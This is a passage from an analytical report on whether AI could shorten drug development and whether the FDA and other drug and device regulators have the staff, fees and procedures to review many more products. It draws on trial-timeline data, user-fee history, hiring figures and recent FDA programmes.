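| Preclinical work (laboratory and animal tests) | 1 year |
| FDA safety check before trials begin | 30 days |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years |

The figures for discovery and preclinical work come from *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. Those for trials and review come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and cover 2011 to 2020. The 30-day figure is the waiting period given in FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*.

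These stages add up to about 16 years. Instant review alone would cut the total to just under 15 years, while instant discovery and preclinical work alone would cut it to about 10.5.

Newer figures change this very little. The median time from the start of phase 1 to approval was 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article in Applied Clinical Trials by an executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) covers 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022, and its medians imply that review took about a year. The next table combines these figures with 5.5 years for discovery and preclinical work.

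| What changes | Years to approval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.5 | none |
| Review is instant | 14.5 | 1.07 times |
| Discovery and preclinical work are instant | 10 | 1.55 times |
| All of these are instant | 9 | 1.7 times |
| Trials take half as long | 11 | 1.4 times |
| Discovery and preclinical work are instant, and trials take half as long | 5.5 | 2.8 times |

The drugs that Wong and colleagues studied reached approval faster, with medians of 7.0 to 8.3 years from the IND. By their figures, instant review would still shorten the whole process by only 7% or 8%.

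Instant discovery is an extreme assumption, because animal tests take months whatever software a company uses. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry*, a think-tank report, cites a study of 15 AI-assisted drug candidates that had reached trials, five of them in under four years rather than the usual five or six. It also cites a projection that AI could cut the time before trials by 25% to 50%, saving 1.4 to 2.75 years.

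### When review takes longer than a year

For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA's ten-month target for a standard review starts 60 days after the company applies, so the review takes about a year. A priority review takes about eight months. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* shows that the agency had met its target for every new drug from fiscal 2025 that it had decided on.

The FDA can meet its review deadline and still refuse to approve a drug. In preliminary figures for applications filed in fiscal 2024, it approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones in the first round of review. Some companies whose applications were not approved in that round need only correct a manufacturing problem. But if the FDA wants another phase 3 trial, its decision could easily delay the drug by three years.

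Most drugs fail long before regulatory review. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that only 6.7% of drugs entering phase 1 win approval, but that 92% of drugs submitted for approval receive it. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate, at 28%.

### Why trials take nine years

Recruiting patients takes up a large part of a new drug's timeline. Applied Clinical Trials reports that enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. At the 2025 pace, recruiting for three consecutive trials would take about four years. Part of the increase comes from a change in the mix of trials. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that cancer trials recruited faster than before but made up a larger share of the total, which cancelled out the gain.

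Researchers then have to wait for results. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives the example of osteoporosis, which weakens bones. A company has to show that its drug prevents fractures, but few patients break a bone in any one year. Phase 3 trials therefore typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

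Gaps between trials also add time. IQVIA's *Global R&D Trends 2025* (2025) puts these at 17 months in total for a typical drug in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022, and the IQVIA Institute reports that they grew by three months in 2025. Many gaps have little to do with regulators. A company may take months to decide whether to continue with a drug, or may not have the staff and money ready for the next trial.

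Regulators affect the length of trials mainly through the evidence they require. If the FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that predicts how patients will fare, a company may not have to wait for the outcome. In osteoporosis, for example, it could measure bone density instead of counting fractures. But Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate. She blames scattered trial data, weak funding and a slow, opaque approval process rather than the science.

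Data from Wong and colleagues give a sense of how much these requirements matter. Drugs that received accelerated approval, which often relies on surrogate endpoints, took a median of 4.9 years from the IND to the marketing application, compared with 7.2 years for drugs in none of the FDA's programmes for speeding up development. The 2.3-year difference is more than twice the time that instant review would save. Some of it is probably due to the types of drugs involved, since many in these programmes treat cancer, where results can come sooner.

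The 30-day check can add much more than 30 days to a drug's timeline if a company has to do extra work to pass it. In June 2026 HHS, the US health department, said that clearer FDA expectations could shorten early trials by six to 12 months. Teslo favours the Australian system, where most early trials need approval from an ethics committee but the company running the trial only has to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told her informally that trial sites there can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as US sites.

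In February 2026, the FDA also cut the number of main trials it requires from two to one, according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials*. Under draft guidance, a company also needs confirmatory evidence. Dropping a trial saves the most time if the company would have run the two in sequence. If it would have run them at the same time, the main benefit is that it spends less money and needs fewer patients.

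### "Dead time" and real-time trials

In April 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said that an average of 45% of the time between phase 1 and the marketing application is "dead time" spent on paperwork and other administrative tasks, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*. If that period lasts nine years, the dead time is about four years, which is four times as long as the FDA's own review.

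The gaps between trials total only about 20 months in IQVIA's figures, so Makary's four years must include a lot of administrative work during trials, some of which companies can't skip.

The FDA hopes that real-time trials will let a drug move from one phase to the next with little or no pause. Hospitals normally send their data to the company, which checks and analyses it before submitting it to the agency. In a real-time trial, the FDA sees agreed safety signals and results while the trial is still running.

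The FDA announced two such trials in April. AstraZeneca is running a phase 2 trial in patients with a type of lymphoma, and Amgen an early trial in small cell lung cancer. The FDA had already received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's trial, so the reporting works technically. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's chief AI officer, said there was an opportunity to cut total trial time by 20% to 40%, or about two to four years. Neither trial has yet shown a saving of that size. After receiving nearly 200 comments, the FDA planned to choose trials for a wider pilot in August, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026).

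Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, support faster development but doubt that early access to data is the best way to achieve it. They have seen many cases where raw data was misleading because of recording errors or events that researchers had not yet captured. They also ask how the FDA could discuss results with a company that is not supposed to know them until the trial ends.

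They are also concerned about false positives. A useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to have an effect in a single analysis at the usual threshold. If the FDA applied the same threshold ten times at even intervals during the trial, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19%. Statisticians can correct for this by setting a stricter threshold for each analysis, but the FDA and the company have to agree on those thresholds beforehand.

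Real-time reporting also can't make patients' outcomes occur sooner. It would help most when a trial has already collected the data that answer its question but nobody has reviewed them yet.

### How many trials can run at once?

Long trials delay each drug, but they need not limit how many drugs reach patients each year. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials each year, successful ones take ten years, and about seven from each year's group win approval. If 1,000 drugs entered each year at the same success rate, about 67 would win approval annually once the first group had finished. Drug companies already work on many drugs at once. At the start of 2026, they had 22,940 candidates in development, according to BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades*.

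The number of large trials is harder to increase. *AI's Potential Must Reconcile With R&D And Regulatory Bottlenecks* (Chancellor, 2024) uses the Trialtrove database to put the industry's capacity at about 1,000 phase 3 trials a year. *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (Muscara and Noll, 2026) uses the same database and reports that companies completed 4,364 trials across all phases in 2025. Its phase 3 counts for the different disease areas add up to about 940, though this total includes some trials more than once.

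These figures measure how many trials companies run, which may be well below what they could run. Completed obesity trials rose from 54 in 2022 to 184 in 2025, and most of the 2025 trials tested drugs of the same type as Ozempic. Companies can evidently expand testing quickly when they expect a large market. But the total across all diseases fell by 11% in 2025, so the growth in obesity trials does not mean every area could triple its trials at the same time.

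Chancellor sees money as the main limit. If an average phase 3 trial cost $50 million, 1,000 of them would cost $50 billion and 10,000 would cost $500 billion. ITIF puts the US drug industry's entire research and development spending in 2023 at $96 billion. A tenfold increase in trials would need far more investment or much cheaper trials.

AI could worsen the shortage before easing it. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs at small companies passed phase 1 in the latest three-year period, well above the rate for comparable drugs. Their phase 2 success rate was about the same as for other drugs. At Norstella's general success rates of 47% in phase 1 and 28% in phase 2, 13 of every 100 drugs entering phase 1 reach phase 3. If 75% pass phase 1 and the phase 2 rate stays the same, 21 reach phase 3, and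 companies need about 60% more phase 3 trials. Roland cautions that the sample of AI-enabled drugs is small, and too few have finished phase 3 to judge how they do there.

A higher success rate in phase 3 would have the opposite effect. Norstella puts that rate at 55%. If AI raised it to 80%, 1,000 drugs in phase 3 would produce 800 successes instead of 550, without additional trials.

Trials can have too few patients even when money is available. Suppose 6,000 people with a rare kidney disease live near a trial hospital and one in ten joins a trial each year. They could fill three 200-person trials a year, so testing 30 drugs in separate trials would take ten years. Researchers need fewer patients if they test several drugs against the same placebo group. If each separate trial gives the drug to 100 people and a placebo to 100, ten trials need 2,000 people. One trial of all ten drugs needs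 1,100. According to HHS, a US research agency is funding new ways to test several treatments at once.

Hospitals also need staff to run the trials. Applied Clinical Trials describes investigators and coordinators facing increasingly complex protocols and more paperwork, often without additional staff. The IQVIA executive who makes this point has some reason to emphasise it, because the company sells services to relieve the problem, but a staff shortage could plausibly slow trials. If two trials compete for the same nurses and patients, both may take longer to enrol enough patients, and the shortage of trial capacity would then appear in the statistics as slower recruitment.

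Long trials also affect which drugs companies choose to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found 112% more private research investment in blood cancers, where companies can usually rely on quick surrogate endpoints, than in solid tumours. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner would increase investment by 7% to 23%. In osteoporosis, a good animal model helps companies choose drugs that work, and 83.7% succeed in phase 3, but only two candidates remain in late-stage development because the trials cost so much.

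### The Covid-19 vaccines

The first Covid-19 vaccines went through this process much faster. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in March 2020, and nine months later the FDA granted it emergency authorisation, which requires less evidence than full approval. Full approval followed in January 2022.

Much of the time saved on Covid-19 vaccines came from overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. Companies began the large trials in July 2020, while researchers were still following volunteers from the early ones. They also manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and governments took on much of the financial risk.

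Regulators shortened other steps. The FDA took three weeks to decide on the emergency application for Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine. It asked for a median of two months of safety follow-up after the last dose, much less than it would expect for full approval. But the companies still ran large trials, with about 30,000 participants in Moderna's and more than 40,000 in Pfizer's.

The Covid-19 vaccine trials produced results quickly partly because the virus was spreading fast. Pfizer's trial recorded 170 cases in less than four months, 162 of them in the placebo group. A trial of the same size for a drug to prevent fractures would take much longer to give a clear result. Scientists had also studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which part of the virus to target. Volunteers were plentiful, and governments had promised to buy the doses.

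Developers of other drugs could plausibly overlap the same steps if somebody paid for it. Starting a phase 3 trial or building a factory early wastes the money if the drug fails, as most do. A government could accept that loss for a handful of vaccines in an emergency, but not easily for thousands of drugs. The trade association BIO cautioned in 2021 that the speed of Covid-19 products was "not the norm".

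### Would better drugs need shorter trials?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug, he writes, extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worthwhile. If AI produced drugs with much larger benefits, smaller and shorter trials could show that they worked. He thinks a drug could get through the process in about a year, and that many could do so at once.

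In a later interview, Amodei suggested that trials might take one year. Teslo objects that a drug's chance of success doesn't determine how fast its trial runs. Hospitals still have to recruit and follow patients, however confident the company is. Osteoporosis drugs support her point, because they usually succeed in phase 3 but their trials are still very long.

But Amodei's argument in the essay is about how well a drug works, which does affect the size of a trial. Suppose 5% of untreated patients would break a bone within three years. By common statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a three-year trial needs about 5,700 people to detect a drug that prevents 30% of fractures, but only about 400 to detect one that prevents 90%. Alternatively, the company could enrol 5,700 people to test the more effective drug and have a result in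 about three months, provided the drug worked from the first day.

A trial that small would provide little evidence about safety. If 200 people took the drug, the company would have only an 18% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. To have a 95% chance, it would need to give the drug to about 3,000 people, and it would need to follow them for years to find harms that develop slowly. Regulators might accept more uncertainty about a cure for a fatal cancer, but probably not about a drug that healthy people would take for decades.

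Amodei's example of the Covid-19 vaccines also supports his case less than he suggests. He thinks regulators arguably should have approved them in about two months. But trial participants received two doses three or four weeks apart, and the safety follow-up then took another two months. Although the vaccines worked extremely well, approving them on his schedule would have required regulators to accept far less evidence.

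He also hopes that better animal and cell experiments, or computer simulations, will reduce the number of trials that a treatment needs. Teslo replies that AI systems need much more data from people before they can predict trial results with near-certainty, and that collecting it requires trials. If researchers wait 2.3 years for each phase 1 trial before designing the next drug, they can learn from only about four rounds in a decade. Cutting each round to six months would allow 20. Faster early trials could therefore help a great deal even if phase 3 stayed slow.

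The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* proposes that the FDA match its requirements to what remains uncertain about each drug. Laboratory comparisons may already answer most of the questions about a close copy of an approved biological medicine, so another trial of its effectiveness adds little. But an Alzheimer's drug that works in a way nobody has tested in people still needs a real trial. This seems right, and it suggests that Amodei's one-year trials will come first where doctors already understand the disease and can measure the benefit quickly.

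The timelines so far neither confirm nor refute his prediction. Roland finds no improvement in overall speed from AI, but a drug approved in 2025 after ten years of trials and review entered phase 1 in about 2015, long before today's AI systems existed.

If Amodei is right, regulatory review will take up a much larger share of a drug's timeline than it does today. Suppose AI makes discovery and preclinical work ten times faster and trials take one year. A drug would then need about 2.5 years in total, and a standard review would account for almost 40% of that time.

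## Could drug and device regulators handle many more products?

The FDA could probably review twice as many new drugs if it had a few years to hire and train the staff. Company fees would cover most of the cost, but the agency has found it much harder to fill posts than to raise money. In Europe, demand for medical device reviews jumped before enough reviewers were in place, which led to delays.

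### What user fees changed

By the late 1980s, drug applications were growing in number and complexity, but the FDA could hire and train reviewers only as fast as annual budgets allowed, according to American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement*. Reviews were slow, and their length varied widely between divisions. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees. In return, the FDA promised to act on most applications by set deadlines.

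The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the FDA had increased its number of drug reviewers by 77% in the first eight years of charging drug companies user fees. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. It is now 12 months, or eight for priority drugs, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). In 1992, 70% of new medicines were approved in other countries first, whereas about 70% are now approved first in the United States.

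The Chamber, a business lobby, credits the fee programme with the whole change, while economists credit it with much of it. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt and colleagues, 2005) found that the fees substantially reduced approval times beyond what earlier trends would have produced. The share of drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons did not change significantly.

Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003) found in *Approval Times for New Drugs* that the number of FDA staff affected review times more than the source of their pay did. Taxes could therefore have had much the same effect as industry fees, if Congress had provided the money as reliably.

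Faster approval is very valuable. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the first two user-fee laws saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that no more than 56,000 years were lost to drugs that proved unsafe.

### Approvals just before the deadline

A deadline might also lead reviewers to approve a drug before they have settled their doubts about it. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before their deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a drug was later withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the deadline approvals. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 10% of the deadline drugs would be. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the estimate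 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff disputed the data and reported no significant pattern in the agency's own records. In 2012, Carpenter and different colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

The difficulty of some drugs doesn't easily explain the result by itself. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, but the hardest cases presumably ran past their deadlines, and those drugs were in the comparison group.

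The same comparison would be hard to make today. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* lists 11 new drugs and biological medicines that the agency received, gave priority review and approved in fiscal 2025. All 11 approvals came in the last two months before the deadline. This clustering also makes approval times a poor guide to how busy the FDA is, because reviewers with half the work might still finish in the eighth month, and overworked reviewers might meet the same deadline by checking less.

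### How much work is a drug application?

Staff hours per application are a better guide to capacity. The FDA reports them as three-year averages and counts 2,080 hours as one year of full-time work.

| | New drugs and biological medicines | Other new drug applications |
|---|---|---|
| Applications filed in fiscal 2025 | 75 | 82 |
| Average staff hours for each | 7,849 | 2,922 |
| Total work, in staff-years | 283 | 115 |

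The second column covers products such as a new form of an existing drug. Reviewing all 157 applications takes about 400 staff-years. The FDA's figures for its offices add up to about 5,150 full-time jobs in the drug programme, so directly reviewing new applications takes only about 8% of the staff's time.

Much of the remaining work comes from drugs already on the market or still in trials. In fiscal 2025 the agency received nearly 3,500 requests to change how a company makes an approved drug, and 280 main requests to change a drug's approved uses or similar claims about its effects. Staff also review trial plans, advise companies and monitor safety.

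Doubling the number of new applications would therefore require about 400 more people if the other work stayed the same, and about 5,150 if it doubled too. The number needed would start near 400 and rise for years, because every approved drug leads to later requests and needs safety monitoring.

The FDA has coped with moderate swings in workload. It received 175 applications in fiscal 2021 and 129 in fiscal 2024, and the median time to approval was about eight months for priority drugs and 12 for standard ones in both years. Requests for manufacturing changes that need approval in advance rose to 1,667 in fiscal 2025, a third above the five-year average. By the end of September the FDA had acted on 1,045 of them, and it was meeting its deadline in 96% of cases. However, these requests are much smaller than a new drug application, and an increase of a third is far less than a tenfold one.

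### Why hiring lags behind the money

A full application fee is now about $4.6 million. The direct review of a new drug costs about $890,000 at the FDA's average of $236,465 per staff-year, so one fee would pay for about five reviews. Many applicants pay less or nothing, and the fees also support the rest of the programme, but an additional paying applicant brings in more money than its review costs.

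The fee law also lets the FDA raise its revenue target to pay for more staff when it expects more work. Each year, the agency forecasts applications and other work and converts the forecast into staff hours. But Citeline's *US FDA User Fee Staffing* reported in 2022 that the FDA had overruled its own formula every year but one, and that people still considered the ideal number of staff largely unattainable.

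Under the current fee agreement, the FDA promised to fill 352 new posts between fiscal 2023 and 2027. It had filled 275 by September 2025, but only 24 of those in the preceding year, compared with 100 the year before that. Some of the hires it counts were existing staff who changed jobs, which adds no staff unless the agency fills their old posts.

A lack of money did not cause the slowdown. In fiscal 2025 the FDA collected about $98 million more in drug fees than it spent, enough to pay for roughly 415 staff-years, which is slightly more than it would need to double its direct review of new applications. The agency carried $414 million into later years, though it needs part of this as a reserve.

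Filling 400 additional posts would take four years at the 2024 pace and nearly 17 at the 2025 pace. New reviewers also need training. If that takes two years, a reviewer the FDA decides to recruit in 2028 and hires in 2029 would not be fully productive until 2031.

A drug that enters its first trial today probably won't reach the marketing stage for most of a decade, so the FDA, unlike a journal, could see a surge in marketing applications coming and have some time to prepare. But applications to begin trials would surge first. Sponsors pay no application fee for these, and the FDA leaves their review out of its fee-programme performance goals. A shortage of reviewers at that stage might therefore not show up in the agency's main performance figures.

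### Did the staff losses of 2025 slow reviews?

Thousands of people left the FDA in 2025 through retirements, departures of senior officials and staff cuts. The agency still met nearly all its deadlines for the 53 novel drugs it approved that year, according to an Endpoints News analysis cited in The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. The number of approvals was close to the past decade's average of just under 56 a year, as given in American Action Forum's *Novel Drug and Biologic Development*.

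The investment bank RBC found that the FDA missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. The share of applications the agency approved fell to 73%, from about 87% in earlier quarters.

Both findings can be true. Endpoints looked only at approved drugs, so it would not have counted a drug still waiting after its deadline. RBC's figures cover a single quarter, in which a few late decisions could change the percentage a lot. The FDA's own perfect record for new drugs received in fiscal 2025 is also incomplete, because by that September the agency had decided on only 22 of the 69 applications with a standard or priority deadline.

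Some of the strain may show up outside the main reviews. The FDA aims to answer 90% of companies' responses to clinical holds (orders to stop or delay a trial) within 30 days, and had reached 89% in fiscal 2025. A separate FDA report on generic animal drugs has official performance data only up to 7 September because of staff departures and problems with the agency's reporting system.

The FDA can also meet all its deadlines while giving companies less contact with reviewers. In fiscal 2025, it scheduled 249 meetings of a type meant for a narrow set of questions, and chose to answer in writing instead 559 times. A written answer may be all the company needs, but the company can't ask a follow-up question on the spot.

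### The next fee agreement

The FDA and the drug industry have proposed terms for the prescription drug user-fee programme for fiscal 2028 to 2032, which the agency must send to Congress by 15 January 2027. The agreement would keep the current review deadlines, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*. It would also cut the programme's base revenue by about $48 million, mainly because of administrative savings, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). That amount would pay for about 200 staff-years.

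The proposal would set aside money to restore staffing to its fiscal 2025 level. It would also limit the adjustment that raises revenue when the FDA expects more work, and end a separate adjustment for hiring and retaining specialists. It seems designed for roughly today's number of applications. If AI doubled that number in the early 2030s, the agency might have to ask Congress to change the deal before it expired.

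A smaller reserve would also leave less money for hiring early. FDA minutes of the negotiations describe lowering the reserve's maximum from 14 weeks of operating costs in fiscal 2028 to 12 weeks from fiscal 2030. The agency warned companies that its revenue target might rise quickly in the first few years as it rehired.

A change in how the FDA measures efficiency could matter more. An outside contractor would assess the programme by March 2029, and the agency would then decide whether to pass any savings on to companies from fiscal 2030. If AI made reviewers 20% more productive, the FDA could use the gain to review more drugs or to charge lower fees. Companies would have good reason to prefer lower fees until their own applications were delayed.

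### Medical devices

The FDA handles far more devices than drugs because it compares most new devices with existing ones. The maker of a new blood-pressure monitor, for example, can seek clearance by showing that the monitor is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two must have the same purpose, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. This route is called a 510(k), after a section of the law. Many low-risk devices, such as bandages, need no FDA review.

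A high-risk device such as a new heart valve normally needs full premarket approval. The company has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

| Route | Decisions in a typical year | FDA's target for its own review | Target for average total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | about 3,000 | 90 days | 112 days |
| Premarket approval | a few dozen | 180 days, or 320 with an outside panel | 285 days |

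The total includes the time companies take to answer questions. The FDA has a third route, called De Novo, for new devices that carry only low or moderate risk but have nothing similar on the market.

Comparing a new device with an earlier one saves work because reviewers can concentrate on what has changed. But small differences can add up over a chain of such comparisons. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR metal hip based on its similarity to earlier hips, without requiring a new clinical trial. The hip failed so often that the company recalled it in 2010.

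Companies pay user fees for device reviews too, and have agreed on terms with the FDA for the next five years. The deal aims for more consistent reviews rather than shorter ones, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*. A company with a simple device may care more about consistency than about saving a few days, since an unexpected request for a clinical study could delay it by a year.

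### Europe's shortage of notified bodies

Approval capacity has already run short in the EU, where manufacturers pay private organisations called notified bodies to certify all but the lowest-risk medical devices. A law passed in 2017 required more clinical evidence and moved some products into higher-risk classes. Manufacturers also had to get new certificates for devices they were already selling, and notified bodies had to qualify again before they could issue any.

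The law was due to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. Certificates issued under the old rules would remain valid until May 2024 at the latest. By October 2022, the notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new law and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. They expected the total issued to reach about 7,000 by May 2024, when more than 20,000 old certificates would have expired.

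If each old certificate needed one replacement, about 13,000 replacements would still not have been issued by the deadline. At the expected pace of about 260 a month, issuing them would have taken another four years. Hospitals could have lost access to devices that doctors had long used safely.

In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline again, to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. To qualify, manufacturers generally had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024. The extension kept older devices on sale but delayed the stricter checks the law required. It did not help makers of new devices, who had no old certificate to extend.

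Manufacturers were willing to pay, but fees alone could not prevent the shortage because an organisation needed qualified assessors and official designation before it could accept their business. Only 36 notified bodies had qualified by the start of 2023. The number has since grown to about 50, which suggests that capacity responds to demand, but over several years.

The surge came from a rule change that sent thousands of existing products back for review at about the same time. Growth caused by AI would probably be more gradual. However, a regulator could create a similar surge by requiring a new kind of safety test for every AI-based device already on the market. Staggering the deadlines by risk would avoid much of the problem.

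### Software that changes after approval

AI adds to the work of device regulators partly because companies keep updating their software. The FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in mid-2025. Most analyse medical images, and nearly all reached the market through 510(k) clearance.

A company normally needs a new clearance if an update could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If 1,200 devices each had three such updates a year, the FDA would receive 3,600 additional submissions, more than it now clears annually.

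In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to agree to planned changes in advance. The company submits a "predetermined change control plan" with three parts:

- a description of the changes it intends to make
- the method it will use to develop and test them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

For example, a company that sells software for finding lung tumours might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan could require the updated version to find at least 92% of the tumours in 1,000 scans that weren't used to develop it. If the updated version passes, the company can release it without another submission, but it can't use the plan to release a version that finds only 90%.

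This could save far more reviewer time than a faster review of each update. It also gives the FDA less chance to notice a flaw in the company's tests. For instance, the 1,000 scans might come from hospitals with unusually good equipment, and the software might do worse elsewhere. The company would still have to go back to the FDA for some changes, such as using the tumour software to diagnose heart disease.

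### AI inside the FDA

In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, a generative AI tool for its staff. According to the American Action Forum, it helps staff review trial protocols, screen technical documents and identify harmful side effects after approval. FDA officials have described large time savings. One said that review tasks that used to take three days took him minutes in an earlier pilot.

That is an anecdote about particular tasks, and the FDA has not published a controlled measurement of how much time the tool saves over a whole review. In July 2025, CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa invent studies and misrepresent real ones. Staff who must check every reference may save little time. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a fair test would still count the time people spend correcting those that remain.

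The possible gain depends on how much of the work AI can do. If searching and summarising documents takes 30% of a reviewer's time and AI halves it, the review of a new drug falls from 7,849 hours to about 6,670. The same staff could then handle about 18% more applications. To double capacity, AI would have to save half of all review hours, including those that reviewers spend judging whether a drug's benefits justify its risks.

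AI might also make reviews more thorough. A new drug application averages about two million pages, according to *Improving Regulator Capacity through Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis, 2024), a proposal for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. If reviewers gave every page equal attention, 7,849 hours would allow about 14 seconds a page. Reviewers concentrate on the important parts, so a tool that searched the rest for inconsistencies could find problems they don't have time to look for.

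Lewis recommends that the FDA test AI on past submissions before relying on it, comparing AI-assisted reviews with the decisions people made alone. She also wants the agency to organise its data, control who can see companies' secrets, and bring in AI experts who could build the test. Reviewers would help decide how to use the tools.

The test is a good idea, but Lewis suggests running it on drugs that the FDA approved. A system that recommended approving everything would then get every final decision right. The agency should also include applications it rejected. American Action Forum counts 157 rejection letters for novel drugs over the past decade, along with just over 600 approvals. Adding drugs that later proved unsafe would show whether AI could catch problems the original reviewers missed.

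Under the current system, time saved by AI might not lead to earlier decisions. If staff still aim for the deadline, the extra time would let them handle more applications or review each one more closely. Patients would get drugs sooner only if the FDA also changed its targets.

### Decisions in one or two months

The FDA tried shorter review targets in 2025 with the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. A company with a voucher could expect a decision in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. To qualify, a drug had to serve a national priority, such as meeting a large unmet medical need, lowering prices or moving production to the United States.

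McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the FDA awarded 22 vouchers and has approved 12 of the drugs. The programme brought approval forward by eight months or more for several of them, including Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill Foundayo and the first gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness.

A review of 7,849 hours takes about four people a year or 23 people two months. If applications arrived evenly and everyone could work on the same one at once, the FDA could review every new drug in two months with its present staff, without anyone working more hours. In practice, applications arrive in bunches, only a few people may know the disease well, and staff have to wait for factory inspections and answers from the company. A team that spends all its time on one drug also delays its other reviews.

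Two of the early reviews show the risk of a fixed target. *US FDA delays two drug reviews in new voucher program* (Wonder, 2026) reports that FDA scientists raised concerns about safety and effectiveness, including the death of a patient taking one of the drugs, and that the agency delayed both decisions. It put back its decision on Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder by two weeks. Reassuringly, the reviewers could still slow the process. But The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program* reports that some staff working on an anti-obesity pill had permission to skip certain regulatory steps to meet top officials' deadlines. It was also unclear which officials had the legal authority to approve the drugs.

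Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" in RAPS's *DIA*. Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the FDA's drug centre in 2025, argued that the agency should aim for efficiency instead of speed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026).

Others objected to how the FDA chose the drugs. Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) reports complaints that the process was opaque and that political appointees drove it. The American Action Forum found that many of the first 15 recipients had promised to lower prices or move manufacturing to the United States. Those aims may be worthwhile, but they do little to identify which drugs patients need soonest.

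In November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme, but the health department denied this and said it was refining the rules. According to McGovern, the agency has awarded no vouchers since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May, and its career scientists have taken back control of the timelines for the nine remaining drugs. The most recent approvals make the programme's effect harder to judge. One of them, for a pancreatic cancer drug, took about as long as approvals of other breakthrough cancer treatments under the FDA's existing procedures.

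Companies would pay a great deal for faster reviews. An older kind of voucher, which companies can sell to each other, cuts a review by four months and sells for around $100 million, according to Lewis. Buyers therefore pay about $25 million for each month saved, which would cover more than 100 FDA staff-years. Higher fees for faster reviews would easily pay for the extra staff if the agency could find them. The agency would then have to make sure that companies with less money did not wait longer as a result.

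### Relying on another country's review

The European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess a new drug, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. The European Commission then makes the final decision. The whole process usually takes more than a year, so it is not clear that the European system would cope with a surge better than the FDA would.

Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has let companies apply on the basis of an approval from a trusted regulator elsewhere, including the FDA and the European Medicines Agency. The MHRA still makes its own decision, but its staff have less work to do because they can start from the other regulator's assessment. It aims to decide within 60 days in straightforward cases and 110 days in others.

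Regulators could free up time for drugs that none of them has examined by checking each other's reviews instead of repeating them. Suppose a full review took 8,000 hours and checking one took 1,000. Five regulators would spend 40,000 hours if each fully reviewed the same drug, but 12,000 if one reviewed it and the other four checked that review. However, all five might then repeat any mistake in the first review.

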